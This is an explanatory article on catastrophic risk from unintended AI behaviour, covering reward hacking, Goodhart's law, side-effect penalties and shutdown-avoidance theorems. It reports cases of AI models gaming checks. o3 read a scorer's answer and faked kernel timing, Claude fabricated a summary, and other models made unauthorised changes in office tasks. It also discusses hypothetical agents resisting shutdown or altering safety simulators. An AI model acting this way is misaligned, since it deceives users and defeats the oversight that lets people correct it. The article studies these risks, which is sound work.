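# Catastrophic risk from the unintended consequences of advanced AI

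## What counts as an unintended AI catastrophe

An unintended AI catastrophe is harm on a global scale that artificial intelligence systems cause without anyone intending it. It could come from a system that pursues a badly specified goal, from behaviour that a system's makers did not foresee, or from many systems interacting in ways nobody controls. No such catastrophe has happened. People who take the possibility seriously base their concern partly on small failures that are already common, in which a system earns a good score without doing what its users wanted.

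METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clear case of an AI model cheating when neither its developer nor its user intended it to. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. A scoring program would compare the kernel's output with a correct answer and time how long the kernel took. The code o3 wrote searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, which the program had already computed, and returned that answer. It also switched off the synchronisation step that the timing depended on, so the kernel seemed to finish almost instantly. When METR asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR considers the cheating it has seen so far fairly harmless because it is easy to spot.

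In discussions of AI risk, an *accident* is harm from an AI system that neither its makers nor its users intended, as would happen if a hospital relied on o3's fake kernel in a scanner and the scanner failed. *Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. An example would be if a manufacturer told o3 to fake the test so that a faulty scanner would pass. A *global catastrophe* is harm severe enough to threaten human well-being worldwide, up to and including extinction. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent disempowerment. Usage varies slightly, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and humanity could recover.

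### How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

A programmer writing ordinary software tells the computer what to do, whereas the makers of a modern AI model write a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs score well. These numbers, called weights, are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units, which are arranged in layers and together form a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, describes the stages of developing a model.

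Pre-training comes first, and for a language model it consists mostly of predicting text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm, −ln *p*, of the probability *p* that the model gave to the word that did come next. The penalty is about 1.39 when *p* is 0.25 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant.

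In the second stage, post-training, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers can then connect the model to tools such as a web browser and a memory, which turns it into an *agent*, a system that takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision.

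Developers shape a model's behaviour indirectly. They choose the data and the scoring rule, and optimisation finds weights that score well. They cannot simply read the weights to see what training has produced, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the inner workings of these models are poorly understood. Presumably nobody at OpenAI instructed o3 to search a scorer's memory. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests, and takes the cheating as evidence that similar tricks had earned reward during training. This is a reasonable inference, but outsiders seldom see how a leading company trains its models.

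### The main terms

The score in such a procedure is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable target used in place of what people want. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the example of a health-care screening system from 2019 that predicted patients' costs to judge how sick they were. Less money was spent on Black patients' care, so the system rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illness.

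A *side effect* is a change a system makes to the world that its stated goal neither requires nor rules out. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way.

*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means scoring well on the stated target in a way that defeats its purpose. The standard example is a boat in the computer game CoastRunners, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made well known. According to DeepMind (2020), the designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but the agent controlling it also got a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, a common way to make a task easier to learn. The best strategy was therefore to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

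Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which had no general knowledge of boat races or of what people expect from them, o3 could say that its plan for the kernel was not what the user wanted. METR acknowledges that a model might treat such tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are fair, and on some tasks o3 consistently judged its tricks to be in line with the user's wishes. Still, better-informed systems can evidently make this kind of mistake too, because a model's ability to describe people's intentions does not guarantee that it acts on them.

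Models also game their instructions on tasks other than coding. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight test settings, half of them everyday office tasks. In one, a model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging invalid ones, such as another person's. In another, a file that should describe one of the tasks is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, which checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Every leading model in the study gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models did so least often.

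*Goal misgeneralisation* means learning a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one in new situations. A cleaning robot trained only in offices where everything on the floor is rubbish may learn to clear floors, and in a workshop it would then throw away any tools on the floor. This can happen even when the reward contains no error, because removing rubbish and clearing the floor earn the same score in every training office. When Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023, specification gaming was well established, but the examples of goal misgeneralisation were few, open to interpretation and harmless in themselves.

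*Misalignment* is any mismatch between what a system acts to bring about and what its makers or users want. For example, an email assistant is misaligned in a small way if it hides from its user a message recommending a better assistant (another of the eight test settings).

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that affect them. This would happen if an agent copied itself onto computers that its makers could not reach or shut down. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

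### Where the worry comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made much of this argument in a December 1959 lecture, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began with checkers programs that learned from 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction and could then beat the people who had programmed them. The designer of such a machine no longer understands many of the steps behind its decisions. People could perhaps work them out eventually, but the machine is faster than they are, and the damage may be done by then. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

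Wiener's grimmer example was a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to teach it would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started should be sure that its purpose is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

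In this argument, the danger arises only when a system has the wrong purpose and no one can step in. A bottle manufacturer who visits the warehouse every Friday can step in after losing only a week's production. Later formal results on proxies make the first condition more precise, and much of the current disagreement is about the second.

The statistician I. J. Good gave a reason why people might lose the ability to step in. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good considered a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell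 them how to keep it under control (reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). Good still thought that human survival depended on building the machine early.

Half a century later, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley recast the problem in terms of ordinary machine learning. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge when developers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other implementation errors. It divides the subject into five research problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

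| Problem | Where the fault lies | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out most of the environment | Knock over a vase because that way is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | The right objective is too expensive to check often | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
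| Safe exploration | The robot learns by trying things, and some trials do serious harm | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The new surroundings differ from those in training | Use office methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Side effects may not have a simple fix. A designer cannot list every vase in the world, but could penalise change in general by subtracting from the reward a term *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*), the distance between the present state of the room and its state at the start. A robot under this penalty would also resist changes that people make. The penalty could instead compare the room with how it would have been had the robot done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. Another proposal penalises *empowerment*, which measures how much information an agent's choice of action can carry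 into the future state of the world. This measure can understate an action's impact. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for at most one bit, because it can only be pressed or not pressed.

Amodei and colleagues were wary of scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought tended to make discussion speculative and imprecise. But they expected accidents to matter more as systems relied more on reinforcement learning, worked in more complex environments and acted more autonomously. Their paper is good evidence that the mechanisms are real engineering problems, though they did not try to show that the resulting harm could be global.

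### Why accident and misuse do not cover everything

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the division into accident and misuse captures only the last step in a chain of causes, because it suggests that one can always find either a faulty system or a malicious person. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The death was an accident, since nobody intended it, but a better vision system would not have prevented it.

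In other cases there may be no malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recall the argument that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still dispute this, but in that account the trains ran as their builders intended. AI could similarly weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made submarines and mobile missiles much easier to track, a government might fear losing that ability and strike first in a crisis. AI would have raised the risk of a war in which no AI system misbehaved and perhaps none took part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such risks *structural* and compare them to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. They leave open how plausible the nuclear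 scenario is.

Negligence is also hard to fit into the division between accident and misuse. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter reads the post as attributing much of the existential risk to negligent but unintended events, which fall somewhere between the two. Rohin Shah replies that the word "accident" need not excuse anybody, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thinks the word "structural", by contrast, suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

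Shah's usage seems better because it separates intention from blame. A catastrophe is unintended if nobody meant the harm, however careless they were, so this covers structural cases as well as accidents. Some events will still be both misuse and accident. For example, a thief might use an AI agent to attack one bank and unintentionally bring down a country's payment system. Grey and Segerie, who similarly divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which fit no single category.

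### What kinds of evidence there are

No global AI catastrophe has occurred, and an existential one would leave no chance to learn from the mistake, so the evidence has to be indirect. Researchers use conceptual and mathematical arguments to work out what systems of a certain kind would do, but these arguments are only as good as their assumptions about future systems. Experiments show what existing models do in situations that researchers have arranged, which may be unlike the situations that matter. Incidents, including those of 2025 and 2026, show what has happened in the real world, but none was a global catastrophe.

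Hadshar describes what would have to happen for specification gaming to cause a catastrophe. The flaw in a system's goal would have to be subtle enough that people still deployed the system where the stakes were high, and the system's behaviour would then have to diverge extremely from what they intended. The failures seen so far tend to meet only the first condition, or neither. The health-care algorithm went into use with its flaw unnoticed, and its harm was serious but limited. Anyone who looked at the code for o3's kernel would have noticed the flaw.

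The remaining kind of evidence is expert opinion, which can show how people who know the field weigh the arguments, experiments and incidents. But the experts have not seen a catastrophe either, and they base their estimates largely on that same material. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had made a separate observation.

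## The argument from incomplete goals

Wiener's bottle manufacturer went bankrupt because the factory's goal counted bottles and left out everything else the owner cared about. The argument from incomplete goals generalises that story:

1. People care about many things.
2. The goal they give a machine names only some of them.
3. The things it names and the things it leaves out draw on the same limited resources, such as money, land, energy and time.
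4. A machine that optimises the named things strongly enough will therefore use up what the others need.

A machine can cause harm without being hostile. Amodei and colleagues point out that a goal focused on one task "implicitly expresses indifference" to the rest of the environment.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that designers who try to name more things in a goal will still fall further behind as machines gain tools. They reason that the number of things that can go well or badly grows with the combinations of tools, faster than evaluation can expand to cover them. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Wang and Huang also prove, from five assumptions, that an optimised agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out. This neglect might make the product only slightly worse, so the argument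 also needs a reason to think that the neglect could become extreme.

### How far the neglect can go

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give such a reason in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person can change the world only through a robot. A state of the world, *s*, is a list of *L* numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the person cares about. The person's true utility *U*(*s*) is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, rules out states that need more resources than exist. *C* also rises with every attribute, so raising any attribute uses resources. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value *bᵢ*.

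The person gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually and, in the long run, raises the proxy as high as it can go. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

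The main theorem gives the conditions under which a floor is not tolerable. For any level of utility *u*, however low, and whichever attributes the proxy names, the robot will eventually push true utility down to *u* or lower, provided that the floor of an unnamed attribute is low enough. This guarantee holds exactly when the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact (closed and bounded) for every *u*. Loosely, this condition means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.

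Diminishing returns are enough to produce this condition in many cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*), the extra utility per unit of resources used to increase it slightly. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity tends to zero without ever rising as the attribute grows, if *U* and *C* are both sums of a separate term for each attribute, and if the resources needed per extra unit of any attribute never approach zero.

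To illustrate the theorem, suppose people care about two things, *x* and *y*. Their true value is ln *x* + ln *y*, but the proxy counts only *x*. There are 10 units of resources to divide between the two. At the start, *x* and *y* each have 2 units, and 6 are unused.

| What the robot has done | *x* | *y* | Unused | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.39 |
| Spent all the unused units on *x* | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2.77 |
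| Taken 1.5 units from *y* | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.56 |
| Taken almost all of *y* | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 |

At first the robot raises *x* by using spare units, without reducing *y*, and true value doubles. Once the spare units are gone, it can raise *x* only by taking from *y*. At (8, 2), a small transfer from *y* to *x* adds value at a rate of 1/8 per unit moved and removes it at a rate of 1/2. True value drops below its starting level when *x* reaches about 9.58, and it falls without limit as *y* approaches zero. The best division, (5, 5), would have given a true value of 3.22.

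Early success therefore does not show that the goal is safe. Someone who inspected the robot between *x* = 2 and *x* = 8 would have found the proxy and the true value rising together. The goal was just as incomplete then, but spare resources hid the effect of what it left out. Between *x* = 8 and *x* = 9.5, the proxy rises by less than a fifth, while people lose most of what they had gained.

The outcome also depends on how far *y* can fall. If something kept *y* from falling below 1, the robot would finish at (9, 1), where the true value is 2.20, well above its starting value. The theorem predicts disaster only if the goal leaves out something that can fall very far.

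Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their argument with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Overall utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens if the proxy contains any other two of the four. The numbers are invented, so the example illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence about a real platform.

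### Goodhart's law

The example is a case of Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart put forward a version of it in 1975. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. In the regressional variant, the proxy is noisy, so selecting the highest scores partly selects for luck. In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks value in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones, as with the robot that counts only *x*. In the causal variant, the proxy is correlated with value but does not cause it, so raising the proxy does not increase value. In the adversarial variant, someone games the measure.

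According to a result described in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), whether Goodhart's law leads to harm depends largely on how often the proxy is badly wrong. As very large errors become more common relative to very large true values, strongly optimising the proxy first becomes useless and then harmful.

A proxy that correlates well with the true reward in ordinary conditions may still not be safe to optimise. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) notes that optimisation can break the correlation and leave people worse off than they were under the policy they started with. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this problem in language models. Early in training, a high reward goes with real quality, but superficial features can later come to dominate the score. Experimenters have measured this decline.

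### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can never mislead in this way. Take a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, and write *T*(π) for its expected true reward and *P*(π) for its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

*P*(π) > *P*(π′) and *T*(π) < *T*(π′).

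π then scores higher on the proxy, although π′ is truly better. If no such pair of policies exists, switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never makes the true result worse.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, as long as the robot's only choice is whether to clean each room.

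This proxy stops being safe if the robot may also act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A robot that cleans only the attic, at random on two days in five, earns an average of 0.4 on both. The second robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the robot can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless. The simplest version of the proof mixes the best policy with the worst. Suppose that some policy is as good, by the proxy, as a lottery with a 70% chance of the best policy and a 30% chance of the worst, but by the true reward it is only as good as a lottery with a 50% chance of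 each. A lottery with a 60% chance of the best policy is then truly better than the original policy but scores lower on the proxy, so the proxy is hackable. To rule this out, the percentages must match for every policy, and then the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically.

It does not help to consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. But if the list of policies is finite, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. The cleaning robot, for example, had only eight policies when randomness was excluded.

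The theorem implies that a reward for a narrow task is hackable when people judge the results by everything they value. But the definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A reward for washing dishes might count as hackable merely because some policy would leave the dishes dirty but solve climate change, and a robot learning to wash up is unlikely to find that policy. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and in 2022 they thought that developers had usually been able to avoid hacking in practice. METR's results with o3 make the second claim look dated, but the first still holds, so the theorem removes a guarantee of safety without showing how likely harm is.

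### Penalising side effects

Designers who cannot name everything they care about might tell the robot to leave alone whatever they have not named. This works in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because when the robot holds every unnamed attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only if true utility does. But the robot would need to know what those attributes are.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose the attainable-utility penalty as a way around this. Breaking a machine in a factory makes many goals harder to reach, so an agent could detect such damage by monitoring its own ability to reach other goals, even if none of them is the goal people intend.

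The designers first choose some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal *i*, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the reward the agent could expect to collect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅) is the same quantity if the agent begins by doing nothing for one step. The penalty adds up the differences:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

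The agent then maximises its stated reward minus λ × Penalty / Scale, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and Scale is usually the sum of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅).

For example, suppose a robot could collect 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, but 2, 8 and 5 after driving through a conveyor belt. The penalty is 8 + 0 + 1 = 9 and the scale is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the robot loses 0.67 × 9/24, or about 0.25, in reward. It will drive through the belt only if the shortcut adds more reward than that.

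The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Disabling its off-switch makes an agent better able to reach almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds, where an agent might wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt or block a pallet on its way to someone. The full method avoided all five side effects, and every simplified variant failed at least one test. In the crate world, just five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that the ability to reach one goal often goes with the ability to reach others.

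Results in bigger worlds were less consistent. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a game in which patterns of cells grow and die on their own and an agent can destroy them by accident. In the task with the most random change, the penalised agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. In another task it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. When the penalty was strong enough, the agent stopped moving.

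*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains why penalties of this type are hard to get right. Doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for a system driving a car on a motorway. In a chaotic environment almost any action changes the future a great deal, so the penalty either stops the agent from acting or is too weak to matter. The useful range of λ may be so small that designers who lower λ step by step skip over it, going from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

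The choice of comparison also causes problems. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, an agent that has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back on the belt after collecting its reward. Turner and colleagues avoid this by making a fresh comparison at every step, but this also removes the agent's reason to undo real harm. For example, a robot that opens the front door to go shopping may leave it open, even though the wind will knock over a vase inside.

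Perhaps the most basic difficulty is that the size of a change is a poor measure of how bad it is. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. To prevent that, the designers would have to specify which changes are bad, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

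Another approach is for the agent to treat its stated reward as evidence about the true one and act cautiously where the evidence is ambiguous. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) reports promising results for this idea, though only on toy problems.

### Do language models already know what people want?

The argument was easier to accept when designers wrote rewards by hand. Language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, and they respect many limits that nobody states. For example, someone who asks an assistant for a cheap flight does not have to tell it not to steal a ticket.

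*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured unauthorised changes by AI models doing office work. It tested 11 models, most of them since superseded, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task had a hidden list of the changes the user had authorised. In one task, the user asked only for a reply to a customer who had written about an outage, so a model that also commented on a linked internal ticket had overstepped.

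The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests caused much of this. For instance, when a user asked for Alice's "Q3 Plan" email and Alice had sent two, the right response was to ask which one. On such tasks the models acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite an instruction to ask. On clear requests, only 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The study did not measure how much harm these changes would do, but it suggests that models infer most unstated limits and miss some.

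One reply to the objection is that knowing what people want is different from pursuing it, as o3's fake kernel showed. A second is that the theorem applies to any omission, so a goal that covers 999 things out of 1,000 can still end in disaster if the one it omits can fall far enough.

How complete would a goal have to be, then? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a minimum for goals that judge only outcomes and that nobody changes once the agent begins to learn about the world. Let *r*\* be the true reward and *r̂* the proxy. Their mutual information *I*(*r*\*; *r̂*) is, roughly, the number of bits about people's preferences that the proxy contains. For an extremely capable agent to stay above a safety threshold *V*, they prove that

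*I*(*r*\*; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V* ‖ ε).

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to achieve, if it tried. The small number ε reflects what people would get from an agent that optimised a goal unrelated to theirs. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ. The bound is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the goal must identify for at least one to be attainable.

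Whether that is practical depends on the figures. With *V* = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and *p* = one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small compared with the text used to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts by assuming that a single outcome, such as the full future record of a software system, might take terabytes to specify.

The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of any other. An extension allows you to infer values perfectly within a group of similar outcomes, but not from one group to another. Human preferences are far more regular than this, and language models evidently learn many of the regularities. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone could write out a safe goal in advance, but a weaker reason to doubt that a model could learn a goal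 that is good enough.

### Limited optimisation and goals that people can change

Real optimisation also stops well short of the limits in these theorems. Developers, for instance, often keep a language model close to its pre-trained version during reinforcement learning, or end the training early. In the worked example, a robot that stopped at (8, 2) would have doubled the true value. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) describes the related idea that small differences in values lead to importantly different futures, but defines it only for "extreme optimization".

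Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this point, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under mild conditions, some proxy with very little information about people's preferences will still do better than an uninformed policy, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. They attribute the danger to competence, and give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. A capable agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent one would struggle to get any change accepted.

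Limits help, but it is hard to know where to set them. People who see only the proxy cannot tell when they have passed the best point, because the proxy keeps rising afterwards. Tighter limits also make the system less useful, which gives developers a reason to relax them. However, many deployed models no longer learn and do not explicitly optimise a fixed goal. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such models might behave as if they were optimising one.

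The extent of the harm also depends on how much a system controls. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model controls every resource. A system that manages one company's budget could ruin the company, but a global catastrophe would require control over resources that whole populations depend on, or similar failures in a great many systems.

Finally, people can change a goal that is going wrong, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves recommend. If the person in the worked example had switched the proxy from *x* to *y* at (8, 2) and stopped the robot at (5, 5), the true value would have reached its maximum of 3.22. They prove that repeated revision keeps improving the outcome if the person always names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, the robot does not waste resources, and the world does not change too much between revisions.

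*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contains a theorem that supports the same conclusion. The theorem uses a looser definition of hackability than Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable only if optimising it leaves people worse off than some reference policy would. By this definition, a reward that people have repaired with feedback is not hackable. Marklund and colleagues also regard continual revision as promising, though their own theorem covers only fixed goals.

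This seems the best of the three objections, and the argument survives it only if revision fails or comes too late, which might happen. Turner and colleagues point out that correcting a factory robot's reward does not help once the robot has broken the equipment needed for the correct goal. People must also notice that something is getting worse, and they may have left it out of the goal because it was hard to measure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if the robot is free to waste resources, only switching it off immediately rules out a loss.

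The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that strong optimisation will continue after it has begun to do serious harm. Incomplete goals and shared resources are nearly unavoidable, but people live with both all the time, in companies and governments as well as machines, because they can usually step in. An incomplete goal gives a robot no reason to let people adjust that goal, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their remedy works only if the robot does not hinder such adjustments.

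## The argument that capable systems would gain unintended power

The argument from power-seeking is that a sufficiently capable machine would resist people who tried to correct its goal. In this literature, a system *seeks power* if it acts to increase its ability to reach many different goals. It needs no ambition or other human motive to do so, because money, computers and continued operation would help with almost any task. A system with a flawed goal would use these resources to pursue that goal, and anyone who might correct the goal would be an obstacle. A mistake in the goal of a system that runs one factory could therefore harm people who have nothing to do with the factory.

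### Instrumental convergence

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that the same means serve very different goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. Omohundro thought that, without special precautions, even this robot would resist attempts to switch it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, since all of this would help it win at chess.

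The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the claim more carefully in 2012, in a passage that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) quote in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. He argued that some means raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many kinds of intelligent agent will probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goal, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Survival matters because a system cannot finish a task once someone has switched it off. Keeping the present goal matters because a machine meant to make paperclips would make fewer of them if someone changed its goal to making staples, which is a loss by its present goal.

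In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined this with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine would not acquire decent goals merely by becoming more intelligent. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had imagined a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The machine might turn the whole planet, including its people, into computers to work on the proof.

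Something can be useful for achieving a goal without being worth pursuing. More money would help most people with their plans, but few rob banks, partly because they might get caught and partly because they care about the people they would hurt. Similarly, a chess robot that is bad at breaking into computers does better by sticking to chess. The argument therefore applies mainly to systems that are capable enough to get away with taking power and whose goals give little weight to those who would lose it.

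### A theorem about shutdown

Critics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador suspected that these worries came from imagining machines as people. Turner and colleagues tried to settle the question mathematically by studying the best policies for many possible goals.

Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose freely among three others. If each outcome's reward is drawn separately at random from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best for three quarters of reward functions. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be best for 99% of reward functions.

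The theorem does not depend on drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six give the highest reward to shutdown, and the other 18 give it to A, B or C. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an option, they mean that at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the alternative. The proof shows that for every reward function that makes shutdown best, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and A produces one that makes staying on best. Staying on is therefore best in at least as many assignments as shutdown, and the assignments in which B or C is best put it strictly ahead.

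Turner and colleagues also define power as a number. The power of a state *s* is the average, over possible reward functions *R*, of how well an agent starting there could do:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the total reward from the best policy, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot affect, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw, and staying on has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

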